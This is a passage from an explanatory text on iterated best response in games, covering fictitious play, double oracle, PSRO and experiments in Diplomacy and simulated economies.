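They also point out that their count gives equal weight to every possible set of preferences. Congestion games are a tiny fraction of all games by this count, but they are a good model of traffic. If agents compete for roads or share a reward, the game's potential function is a much better guide to whether the loop will settle than the behaviour of a typical random game.

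A best-response graph shows which way players want to move but not how much they would gain. If no player could gain more than ε by deviating at any profile in a cycle, whether or not it is their turn, then every profile in the cycle is an ε-equilibrium, and for practical purposes the loop has already succeeded. Knowing that some path leads to an equilibrium is also of little use if players moving in random order would take too long to reach it.

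## Does responding to past policies stop the cycling?

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players start with rock and always best respond to the other's latest action, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The plain loop never settles, because the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3.

Two common methods use older policies as well as the latest ones. *Fictitious play*, which found the equilibrium for the drivers on two roads, responds to the average of the others' past policies. *Double oracle* collects past policies, solves the game restricted to them, and responds to the solution. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play slowly approaches the even mixture, and double oracle reaches it in three rounds.

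### Fictitious play

In symbols, agent $i$'s next policy satisfies

$$\pi_i^{t+1} \in BR_i\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_{-i}^{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in favour of rock, then paper. After round 4, each has shown rock once and paper three times. Against those four actions, rock would have scored −3 in total, paper 1 and scissors 2, so both players choose scissors in round 5. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives formulas for the whole sequence, which begins as follows:

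| Rounds | Both players show | Rock, paper, scissors so far | NashConv of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2–4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | 1 |
| 5–9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.22 |

The players never stop cycling through the three actions. But each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of all rounds, and the averages settle. After 900 rounds, the three actions have been played 280, 300 and 320 times.

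As in the road example, the solution is the average policy, not the latest one, which an opponent can always beat. When each policy is a plan for a whole match, a player can follow the average by picking one past policy at random before the match and using it throughout.

At the end of each scissors run, NashConv is $4/(3\sqrt{t})$ after $t$ rounds, so reaching 0.01 takes about 17,800 rounds. NashConv rises briefly whenever the players switch, for example from 0.27 after round 15 to 0.38 after round 16.

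### How slow can it be?

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it works for every two-player zero-sum game, in the sense that the NashConv of the averages shrinks to zero. Her proof implies a rate of at least

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

for players with $m$ and $n$ actions. This is a very weak guarantee. With 100 actions each, halving NashConv could take $2^{198}$ times as many rounds, or about $4 \times 10^{59}$. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always $t^{-1/2}$, as in rock-paper-scissors.

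Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved the strong form of the conjecture, which allows players to break ties however they like. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to $n$, and the first wins 1 from the second if the numbers match. For some ways of breaking ties, fictitious play converges at a rate of only $t^{-1/n}$. Starting from two numbers, they build the slow sequence for each larger $n$ out of slow sequences for $n-1$.

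This left open whether the slow rate came only from unlucky ties. In this game it did, since later work proved a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for players who always break ties in the same order. But Wang found a game with ten actions per player, and no ties after the first round, in which the rate is $t^{-1/3}$. Wang's game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In a single copy, the gain from deviating builds up quickly at first and then more slowly, because the runs get longer. In Wang's game, play moves to another copy before the slowdown has much effect, and each copy behaves almost as if it had restarted when play returns to it.

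Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to arbitrarily slow rates. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player and a rate of $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the first round, so no single negative power of $t$ bounds the rate for all zero-sum games. For $k = 10$, each player has 116 actions, and halving NashConv takes 1,024 times as many rounds. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof in Lean.

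These games were built to make convergence slow. Daskalakis and Pan also simulated zero-sum games with random payoffs, and the results were consistent with Karlin's rate. Nobody has a general description of the games in which that rate holds.

Fictitious play can converge much faster if each player counts the opponent's latest action twice, a variant called *optimistic* fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, with the same start and the same rule for ties, the players then show rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. The counts are even after these six rounds and after every third round that follows. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) tested this variant on several kinds of zero-sum games with up to 25 actions per player. The total that players lost by not having chosen the best fixed action from the start stayed bounded, while under ordinary fictitious play it grew roughly with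 the square root of the number of rounds. Dividing by the number of rounds gives a NashConv that falls as $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt{t}$. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), which reviews such variants and proposes another, reports that fictitious play in continuous time also has a rate of $1/t$.

### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem covers only zero-sum games. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never settles. One version is rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they tie. The only equilibrium is still the even mixture, which gives the players an expected payoff of 1 each.

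Suppose the players start with rock against scissors and break ties as before. The first player wins. The second then switches to paper, which beats rock, the first switches to scissors, and so on:

| Rounds | First player | Second player | Length of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | 1 |
| 2–4 | rock | paper | 3 |
| 5–12 | scissors | paper | 8 |
| 13–33 | scissors | rock | 21 |
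| 34–88 | paper | rock | 55 |
| 89–228 | paper | scissors | 140 |

Each phase is about two and a half times as long as the one before and, by its end, makes up about 60% of all rounds played, so the averages keep swinging however long the players continue. In the zero-sum version, each phase is only two rounds longer than the one before.

Failing to converge also benefits the players here. They never tie, so they share 3 points in every round, compared with an expected total of 2 in equilibrium.

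### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), wanted to plan a robot's route past hidden cameras. The robot chooses among a huge number of routes and its opponent among many camera positions. If either side's choice is fixed, however, finding the other's best response is an ordinary planning problem. Their double oracle algorithm exploits this. It works as follows:

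1. Start with a small set of policies for each player, such as one each.
2. Fill in a payoff table for all combinations of these policies.
3. Compute an equilibrium of this small game. It may mix several policies.
4. For each player, compute a best response to the other's mix, choosing from *all* policies in the full game.
5. Stop if neither best response gains anything. Otherwise, add the best responses to the sets and return to step 2.

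In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock:

| Round | Actions collected | Solution of the small game | Best response | Gain per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | any | 0 |

Because rock stays in the set, the solver has to take it into account when scissors arrives, and the cycle ends.

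Here the algorithm had to collect every action in the game. It saves work only if some equilibrium uses a small part of a large set of policies. In one of McMahan and colleagues' examples, the opponent could put a camera in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, but four of these 32 options had 99% of the probability in the solution. For their routing problems, the best-response methods were at least ten times as fast as solving the full game directly.

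### Why the stopping test works

Let $\sigma$ be the solution of the small game, and $\Pi_i$ the set of all of agent $i$'s policies in the full game. An exact oracle finds

$$b_i = \max_{\pi_i \in \Pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

If no agent finds an improvement, then $b_i = U_i(\sigma)$ for all $i$. For any policy $\pi_i$ in the full game, we therefore have

$$U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) \le b_i = U_i(\sigma)$$

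Mixing policies can't help either, so no agent can gain by deviating alone. $\sigma$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the full game, which includes the policies that nobody added to the table. By the same argument, if every gain is at most ε, $\sigma$ is an ε-equilibrium. The proof works for any number of agents and any payoffs.

The algorithm must also stop eventually if the game has finitely many pure policies. If any agent's best response is not yet in its set, the round adds at least one new policy, which can happen only finitely many times. If every agent's best response is already in its set, the gains are zero and the algorithm stops, because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the small game and no policy in the sets can gain against it.

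In a two-player zero-sum game, one can also stop early and measure how far the result is from equilibrium. The first player's payoff from a best response to $\sigma_2$ is an upper bound on their equilibrium payoff, and their payoff from $\sigma_1$ when the second player best responds is a lower bound. NashConv is the difference between the two bounds.

With an approximate oracle, the test shows only that the oracle found nothing better. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for a result that nobody could improve on with the computing power available.

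### PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, generalises double oracle to games where nobody can compute exact payoffs or best responses. PSRO estimates the payoff table by playing the policies against each other many times. It typically uses deep reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses, and it draws the opponents' policies for each training match from the current mix.

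The solver in step 3 can also be anything that turns a payoff table into a mix for each agent. This makes several methods special cases of PSRO:

- If the solver puts all the weight on the latest policy, PSRO is iterated best response.
- If it weights all policies so far equally, PSRO is fictitious play.
- If it computes a Nash equilibrium of the small game, PSRO is double oracle.

A Nash equilibrium isn't always the best mix of past policies to train against. In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium is pure paper, so the new policy trains only against paper. That is harmless in a game with three actions, but in a long game the new policy may never learn how to reply to older opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the set a minimum probability of being the opponent.

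NashConv may also go a long time without falling, and it can even rise until the last round. An alternative is to choose the mix that is hardest to exploit in the *full* game. If the set contains rock and paper, pure paper loses 1 to scissors, but a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper loses at most 1/3 to anything. NashConv then cannot rise as the sets grow, because the old mix remains available.

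But this breaks the argument that the algorithm stops only at an equilibrium. Paper and scissors each win 1/3 on average against the new mix, so an oracle can return paper, which adds nothing to the set even though the mix is not an equilibrium. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) makes the related criticism that such methods don't check whether a new best response improves the set as a whole.

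### What it costs

For $n$ agents with $K$ policies each, the payoff table has $K^n$ cells, each with a payoff for every agent. If the agents are interchangeable, the same count as for industry states reduces this to $\binom{K+n-1}{n}$. With ten policies per agent:

| Agents | Cells | Cells if agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10 million |

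Adding an eleventh policy for each agent requires 21 new cells with two agents and 61,051 with five. Each cell may need many simulated matches. If the result of a match typically differs from its mean by about 1, estimating the mean to within about 0.01 takes around 10,000 matches.

Bighashdel and colleagues suggest training a model to predict payoffs for unsimulated combinations. Lanctot and colleagues avoid the table with a parallel version of PSRO that estimates each policy's value from samples during training. Its storage grows only as $n^2K^2$, but its policies respond to slightly outdated copies of each other.

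The number of rounds can also be very large, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) show in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. In their example, two players each name a number, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to any number below the maximum is therefore the next number up, so a player who starts at 0 adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to the maximum. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the maximum.

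If the players pick their numbers one binary digit at a time, the description of the game grows only in proportion to the number of digits $k$, but double oracle takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds from a random start. With 20 digits, that is on the order of a million rounds. The algorithm doesn't get close to an equilibrium much sooner.

Other games with equally many policies are much easier to approximate. Suppose one player has to guess the other's string of 20 binary digits. The exact equilibrium mixes over all of the roughly one million strings, but double oracle finds a 0.01-equilibrium in about 200 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play, even in games with too many policies to list.

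### A solver that a language model wrote

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) looked for a better solver for the small game using AlphaEvolve, the language-model search that Hennes and colleagues also tried. The search started from code that weights all policies equally and favoured versions that reached low exploitability on four training games. It produced SHOR-PSRO, where SHOR stands for "smoothed hybrid optimistic regret".

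The core of SHOR-PSRO is *regret matching*, which in this version works as follows:

1. Start with an even mix for every agent.
2. Compute how much each of an agent's policies would earn against the others' current mixes, and subtract the average over that agent's policies.
3. Add the results to a running total for each policy, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Choose policies in proportion to their totals, and return to step 2.

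The solver repeats this at least 1,000 times, with more repetitions as the set of policies grows, and uses the average mix as the target for the next best response. SHOR-PSRO adds to this core by extrapolating from the last change in payoffs (the "optimistic" part), giving a small bonus to policies that agents rarely use, and blending in a softmax response whose weight falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds of PSRO. To measure exploitability, it uses a separate solver that returns the latest mix instead of the average.

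Li and colleagues tested it on 18 games: six kinds of poker, six versions of the bidding game Goofspiel, three of liar's dice, two of Battleship, and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. Three of the poker games have three or four players, and the rest of the games have two. The largest game has 347,810 *information states*, meaning situations a player can tell apart. They computed best responses and payoffs exactly, so the tests compare only the solvers.

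Compared with five older solvers, SHOR-PSRO had the lowest exploitability after 100 rounds in 12 of 18 games and was among the best three in the other six. Exploitability here is NashConv divided by the number of players. In three-player Kuhn poker, a game with one card per player, SHOR-PSRO's exploitability fell below 0.001.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the solver to see which ones mattered. Removing regret matching made exploitability on a typical test game about 19 times as high, but removing the softmax blend lowered it by about 5%. The second result suggests that AlphaEvolve had partly fitted the solver to its four training games. They therefore wrote a much simpler solver, PM-PSRO, which uses regret matching with payoffs measured relative to the average and drops nearly everything else. Its exploitability was about 9% higher than SHOR-PSRO's on the training games but 13%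 lower on the others.

Both solvers also beat the older ones on thousands of random zero-sum games with three to five players. But neither comes with a proof of convergence, and both came from a single run of AlphaEvolve. Li and colleagues did not test them with learned best responses, which PSRO would need in larger games.

### More players, or other payoffs

In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming solves the small game quickly, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Neither is true in general. Finding an equilibrium of the small game is PPAD-complete for two players whose payoffs don't sum to zero. It is at least as hard for three or more players, even when their payoffs do sum to zero, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

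There may also be several equilibria, and the one the solver picks affects which policies PSRO adds next. In the example of the couple choosing between opera and football, if the solver always picks the opera, PSRO will train policies only for evenings at the opera.

Averages also guarantee less. In general, they may only lead to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of policies such that no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy $\pi_i'$ while the others follow their parts of the draw:

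$$\sum_{\pi} \mu(\pi)\, U_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_{\pi} \mu(\pi)\, U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } \pi_i'$$

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do many distributions in which the agents' choices depend on each other. Learning algorithms such as regret matching come to satisfy it because they have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run an agent earns on average at least as much as its best fixed policy would have earned against what the others did.

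For two players in a zero-sum game, this is enough. Let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the two players' average policies under $\mu$. By the condition above, the first player can get at most $U_1(\mu)$ against $\bar\pi_2$, and the second at most $U_2(\mu)$ against $\bar\pi_1$. These two limits add up to zero, so

$$\text{NashConv}(\bar\pi_1, \bar\pi_2) \le U_1(\mu) + U_2(\mu) = 0$$

and the averages form a Nash equilibrium.

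The proof fails for the couple. Suppose they toss a coin and go together to the opera or the football. Each gets 1.5 on average, and neither would gain by committing to one outing, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each person's average policy is to go to each event half the time. If they follow these policies independently, without the shared coin, they miss each other half the time and get only 0.75 each. Either could then get 1 by always going to the event they prefer, so NashConv is 0.5.

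A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be unconvincing because a player may want to switch actions after learning its own part. In the zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play had both players showing the same action in every round. Over the long run, this is like drawing "both rock", "both paper" or "both scissors" with equal probability. Committing to one action would earn 0, the same as following the draw. But a player who learns that its own part is "rock" knows that the opponent is also showing rock, and would switch to paper. A *correlated equilibrium* is stricter because it requires that players not want to switch even after learning their own part. Garrido-Merchán points out that people often credit no-regret learning with reaching correlated equilibria, when it reaches only the coarse kind.

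Bighashdel and colleagues describe JPSRO, a version of PSRO that computes correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. These equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and JPSRO provably converges to one. They are a reasonable goal if a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can coordinate the agents. If the agents have to act independently, we still need to find a Nash equilibrium.

### A limit on all such methods

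Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled rule for updating policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. A rule is *uncoupled* if each player's changes don't depend on the other players' payoffs. A player may still use its own payoffs and observe what everyone does.

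The theorem assumes that players adjust their mixes smoothly in continuous time, using a deterministic rule that depends only on everyone's current mix. Exact best responses jump, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but fictitious play, which uses them, still cycles in Shapley's game. Softmax responses are smooth, and the theorem covers their continuous-time version.

Robinson's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because players in a zero-sum game who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's, so being uncoupled is no restriction. The same is true of teams with a shared reward. The theorem also doesn't apply to PSRO with a central solver, because the solver has access to all agents' payoffs. The difficulty there is computing an equilibrium of the small game.

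Random choice combined with a short memory also helps. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has a pure equilibrium, uncoupled players who remember the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. A player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in both rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. This is little more than blind search. If 20 agents have two actions each and there is one pure equilibrium, a random draw lands on that equilibrium about once in a million rounds, and the agents have to land on it twice in a row before they stay there.

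## What happened when the loop was run on large games?

No known theorem guarantees that iterated best response will converge in a large game where the players' interests partly conflict and partly overlap. It may still work in practice, and the most detailed tests come from the board game Diplomacy and from simulated economies. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in both, so the results also depend on how researchers approximated them.

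### Seven-player Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever holds 18 wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so if a French unit in Paris and a German unit in Munich both try to enter Burgundy, neither gets in. If another French unit, in Marseille, supports the move, France has two units against one and succeeds, unless Italy attacks Marseille, cancelling the support. Players therefore need each other's help, but a player with predictable orders is easy to beat.

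Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, studied Diplomacy without its usual negotiation between turns. Every player can see the whole board, so the only hidden information is what the others are about to do.

The difficulty is the size of the game. The first turn has 22 units with about ten possible orders each, which makes about $10^{22}$ combinations. A typical later turn has about $10^{46}$, and the largest turn in a collection of human games had $10^{64}$. Anthony and colleagues estimate the size of the tree of all possible games at about $10^{900}$, compared with $10^{123}$ for chess.

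The starting point was a neural network that imitates people. DipNet, an earlier network of this kind, learned from about 150,000 human games and easily beat all previous programs, which followed handwritten rules. Its developers then tried to improve it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm but had little success.

### Sampled best response

To improve on the imitation network, Anthony and colleagues used an approximate oracle called *sampled best response*. For a player $i$ in position $s$, it works as follows:

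1. Draw $B$ sets of orders for the six opponents from their current policy. Call them $b_1, \dots, b_B$.
2. Draw a number of candidate sets of orders for player $i$ from a network.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the score

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} V_i\big(T(s, c, b_k)\big)$$

4. Play the candidate with the highest score.

Here $T$ is the position that results from the orders, and $V_i$ is a network's estimate of how well player $i$ will do from there.

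Unlike an exact best response, this procedure looks only one turn ahead, relying on the network for the rest of the game. It also considers only a few of the player's possible orders and uses a small sample from the opponents' policy instead of the full policy. In training, $B$ was only 2, and half of the 16 candidates came from the original imitation network. All candidates faced the same two sets of opposing orders, so none could win by drawing easier ones.

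In each round of the loop, all seven players choose their orders by sampled best response, and a new network learns to imitate these choices and predict the games' results. The players share one network, so they all update at once, as the four Cournot firms did when their outputs swung out of control.

Anthony and colleagues compared three versions:

- In the *plain loop*, the opponents' orders come from the latest network.
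- With *network averaging*, the network learns to imitate the average of all best responses so far, and the players respond to that average. This approximates fictitious play, but the network has to keep imitating old and possibly weak responses.
- With *opponent averaging*, the network imitates only the newest best response, but the opponents' orders come from a randomly chosen past network, the same one for all six. This also approximates fictitious play, and it can use the newest network to propose candidates and judge positions.

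The table shows the average score of one agent against six copies of another. A win scores 1, and if the game runs out of time, the survivors share 1 equally. Identical agents would therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%.

| One agent | Six DipNet | Six network averaging | Six plain loop | Six opponent averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Network averaging | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
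| Plain loop | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Opponent averaging | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three versions greatly improved on imitation. One plain-loop agent scored 20.7% against six copies of DipNet, while one DipNet scored 1.8% against six copies of the plain-loop agent. Opponent averaging did best of the three, but the plain loop scored nearly as well.

Against DipNet, however, the order was reversed, and network averaging did best. The choice of candidates also mattered. When the plain loop took candidates only from its own latest network, and none from the imitation network, it scored 14.3% against six DipNet agents, although a single DipNet agent scored 0.5% against six copies of it. In a seven-player game, an agent does well partly by fitting in with the others' habits, such as which moves they tend to support. An agent can therefore be very strong among copies of itself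 but only average among players who learned from people. Anthony and colleagues suggest that candidates from the imitation network kept their agents closer to a human style.

### Steady progress, but far from equilibrium

The plain loop trains each network only against the one before it, so it could easily have cycled through strategies without improving. Anthony and colleagues saved networks at regular intervals and played them against each other. Nearly every network beat all earlier ones. The researchers also computed an approximate equilibrium of the game in which each of the seven players picks one of the saved networks to play for it. For both the plain loop and opponent averaging, this equilibrium put most of the probability on the most recent network.

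The final networks were then tested by searching for policies that could exploit them. The exploiters were also sampled best responses, but with 256 candidates instead of 16. The strongest exploiters scored 48% against six copies of a trained agent.

Since identical agents average 14.3%, a player could gain about 34 percentage points by deviating alone. Summed over the seven countries, this gives a NashConv of at least 2.4. The maximum is 6, because the seven scores always add up to 1 and no deviator can score more than 1. The true figure is probably higher than 2.4, because the exploiter's advantage against the plain loop grew from 16 points with one sampled set of opposing orders to 25 with two and 34 with four, with no sign of levelling off.

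During training, exploiters that could not use the target's own networks to propose orders or judge positions became less successful. The strongest exploiters, which could use those networks, remained almost as successful as before.

This is compatible with the steady progress against earlier networks, because those networks weren't built to beat the later ones. A chess player who improves every year can beat their former selves and still lose to someone who has studied their games.

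The loop had not settled either. Anthony and colleagues gave a final plain-loop network one more round of sampled best response during play, with more candidates than in training. It scored 37.8% against six plain-loop networks from other training runs, compared with an average of 12.9% without the extra round.

### Why noise helps

Anthony and colleagues also tested the loop on Colonel Blotto, a game small enough for exact calculation. Each player distributes coins over several fields. The player with the most coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. With ten coins and three fields, a player can distribute the coins in 66 ways.

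The exact plain loop made no progress. With two players, its policy remained fully exploitable after every round, because any fixed distribution loses to some other one. For example, (5, 3, 2) loses two of three fields to (6, 4, 0). Mixing evenly over all tied best responses gave a policy that was somewhat harder to exploit but did not improve over time, while exact fictitious play improved steadily.

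The plain loop did much better with sampled best responses. In games with three to five players, it came about as close to equilibrium as a version of fictitious play that used the same kind of oracle. Having the loop respond to past policies usually brought it closer.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how noise can have this effect. Both players use the same policy, which at first always plays rock. A noisy best response is computed by drawing one action from the opponent's policy and two candidate actions uniformly at random, then keeping the candidate that does better against the opponent's action. Against rock, the result is paper with probability 5/9, rock with probability 3/9 and scissors with probability 1/9. These probabilities become the policy for the next round.

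| Round | Exact loop | Noisy loop: rock, paper, scissors | Deviation gain in the noisy loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 1 | paper | 33%, 56%, 11% | 0.22 |
| 2 | scissors | 23%, 38%, 38% | 0.15 |
| 3 | rock | 33%, 30%, 37% | 0.07 |
| 4 | paper | 35%, 33%, 33% | 0.02 |

In the exact loop, the deviation gain is 1 in every round. The noisy loop quickly approaches the even mixture, because the oracle returns different actions on different tries and no action ever gets all the probability. The noise acts much like the softmax response in the road example.

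The noise that breaks the cycle in this example comes from the oracle's limited choice of candidates. If the oracle could choose from all three actions but still drew only one opposing action, the players would go from all rock to all paper to all scissors, exactly as they would without noise.

Noise also limits how close the loop can get to an equilibrium. In a two-player Blotto game with 3,003 actions per player, fictitious play with sampled responses reached an accuracy in one second that took exact fictitious play over three hours. But the sampled version eventually stops improving, and the exact version can overtake it given enough time.

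In the Blotto experiments, Anthony and colleagues measured the exact loop by its NashConv but the noisy loop by its distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is an easier target. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how close the noisy loop came to a Nash equilibrium.

Noise seems to have helped in Diplomacy too. The exploiters did better when the trained agents played almost deterministically. When Anthony and colleagues applied one more sampled best response to the final plain-loop network, the exploiter's advantage fell from 34 points to 19. An exact best response would have been deterministic and probably very easy to exploit.

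### Later Diplomacy systems

Later systems mostly replaced the best response with a search for an equilibrium of the current turn. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, describe a typical method, called *piKL-Hedge*. It repeatedly updates all players' policies for the turn, giving each set of orders $a$ a probability of

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)^{\beta}\, e^{Q_i(a)}$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the value of the orders against the other players' policies, and $\tau_i(a)$ is the probability that a network trained on human games gives them. This is a softmax response with human play as the default policy, and a higher β keeps it closer to that default.

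Two systems from 2021, DORA and DNVI, combined equilibrium search with reinforcement learning. DORA learned from scratch, while DNVI started from human games. Cicero, from 2022, used human games and an algorithm related to piKL-Hedge, and needed up to 448 graphics processors to play its training games.

DipLLM is a large language model that Xu and colleagues trained to imitate the results of such a search. They had DipNet play games, used piKL-Hedge to evaluate the possible orders, and trained the model to favour those with high values. The model writes one unit's order at a time, given the orders it has already written, so it chooses from about 26 options at each step instead of from every combination of orders for up to 34 units.

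To compare the systems, Xu and colleagues squared each player's number of supply centres and divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with ten centres facing six players with four each would score 100/196, or 51%. In matches of one agent against six copies of another, without any search during play, the average scores were:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% |
| Cicero | 20.8% |
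| DNVI | 6.6% |
| DORA | 5.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% |

DipLLM also won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that used search during play. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, the full system scored 29.4%. Without the extra training, the model scored 9.9%, and a trained model that wrote all its orders in one go scored 0.8%.

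These results show that DipLLM is strong but don't show that it is close to an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues prove that their training target leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Diplomacy has seven players. Their tests compare DipLLM with existing systems. The 2020 agents also did well against existing systems, yet an exploiter could score 48% against those agents.

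### An economy in which everyone learns

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy in which 100 consumers, ten firms and a government all learn. The model avoids two common simplifications in economics: assuming that prices always balance supply and demand, and letting one average household represent all households.

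Each quarter, consumers decide how much to work, which firm to work for, and what to buy. Firms set wages and prices. The government sets tax rates and divides the revenue equally among the consumers. If a firm runs out of goods, its customers get less than they ordered. Everyone can see all prices, wages and inventories, but each agent's budget is private.

All agents of one type share a network, so there are only three policies to train. Each network also receives information about the individual agent, such as how much a consumer dislikes working, so consumers can still behave differently.

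If all agents start learning at once, the economy often shuts down. An untrained firm may set its prices so high that consumers have no reason to earn money. They stop working, and the firm then has no workers or customers from whom it could learn to set better prices. Curry and colleagues therefore trained the agents in stages:

1. Consumers learn while wages and prices are fixed and taxes are zero.
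2. Untrained firms vary wages and prices over a gradually widening range, so consumers learn to respond to all of them.
3. Firms start to learn, while consumers continue.
4. Tax rates start to vary in the same way, and finally the government learns too.

They also phased in the consumers' dislike of work, so that consumers would not give up working before they had discovered its benefits.

In the last stage, everyone adjusts at the same time in small steps, so this is not strictly iterated best response. But the order of the stages serves a similar purpose, because it gives consumers time to approach a best response before firms start to adapt to them, and gives both groups time to do so before the government starts to adapt.

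### How much could anyone still gain?

After training, Curry and colleagues held two of the three types of agent fixed and trained the remaining one further. In the worst of ten runs, the additional gain was below 3% of the total improvement during training for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government. In most runs, it was below 0.2%, 5% and 0.1%, respectively.

All agents of a type change their behaviour together, so these numbers are not deviation gains in the usual sense. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player would gain 2 by defecting alone, but a test that retrained both at once would record a loss of 2 each, because both would learn to defect.

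In the simulated economy, the consumers' average reward sometimes fell when Curry and colleagues trained them further, because they were competing for the same limited goods. A small or negative change in that average therefore does not show that a single consumer had little to gain by deviating alone. The government is a single agent, so the same test does give a lower bound on its gain from deviating.

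### Different runs, different equilibria

Whether firms could export made a large difference. In the open economy, a foreign market buys a limited amount of each good at whatever price the firm sets, as long as the price is above a minimum. A firm whose price is too high for domestic consumers can still sell abroad, which keeps it in business while it learns.

Different runs of the open economy ended with clearly different prices, wages and taxes. Some firms set high prices and relied on exports, while others later lowered their prices and sold to consumers. Social welfare, as the government measures it, ranged from about 3,000 to 4,000. The best fixed tax rate achieved 3,160, so learned taxes did much better than the best fixed rate in some runs and worse in others.

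Without exports, most runs ended with very low wages, little work and little production, though one run reached a much better outcome. In the poor outcomes, changing a tax rate or a price had hardly any effect because there was little income to tax and little demand to attract. No type of agent could therefore improve things much by itself, and the bad outcomes passed the same test as the good ones. The two teammates stuck at 0 when they could have had 100 faced the same problem.

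### PSRO in a smaller economy

*Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024) applied PSRO to an economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. The central bank sets interest rates and tries to keep inflation at 2% while raising production. One household is twice as productive as the other at the first firm, and the two are equally productive at the second.

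The experiment compared PSRO with *independent learning*, in which all agents learn at once and each treats the others as part of its environment. PSRO ran with a Nash solver for eight rounds, and in each round, each type of agent trained for 100 simulated ten-year periods.

Filling in the payoff table took most of the simulations. After eight rounds, each of the four types had nine policies, including its initial one, which made $9^4 = 6{,}561$ combinations. Dwarakanath and colleagues simulated each combination ten times, or about 65,600 runs, compared with 3,200 for training. PSRO took about seven hours, while independent learning took less than one.

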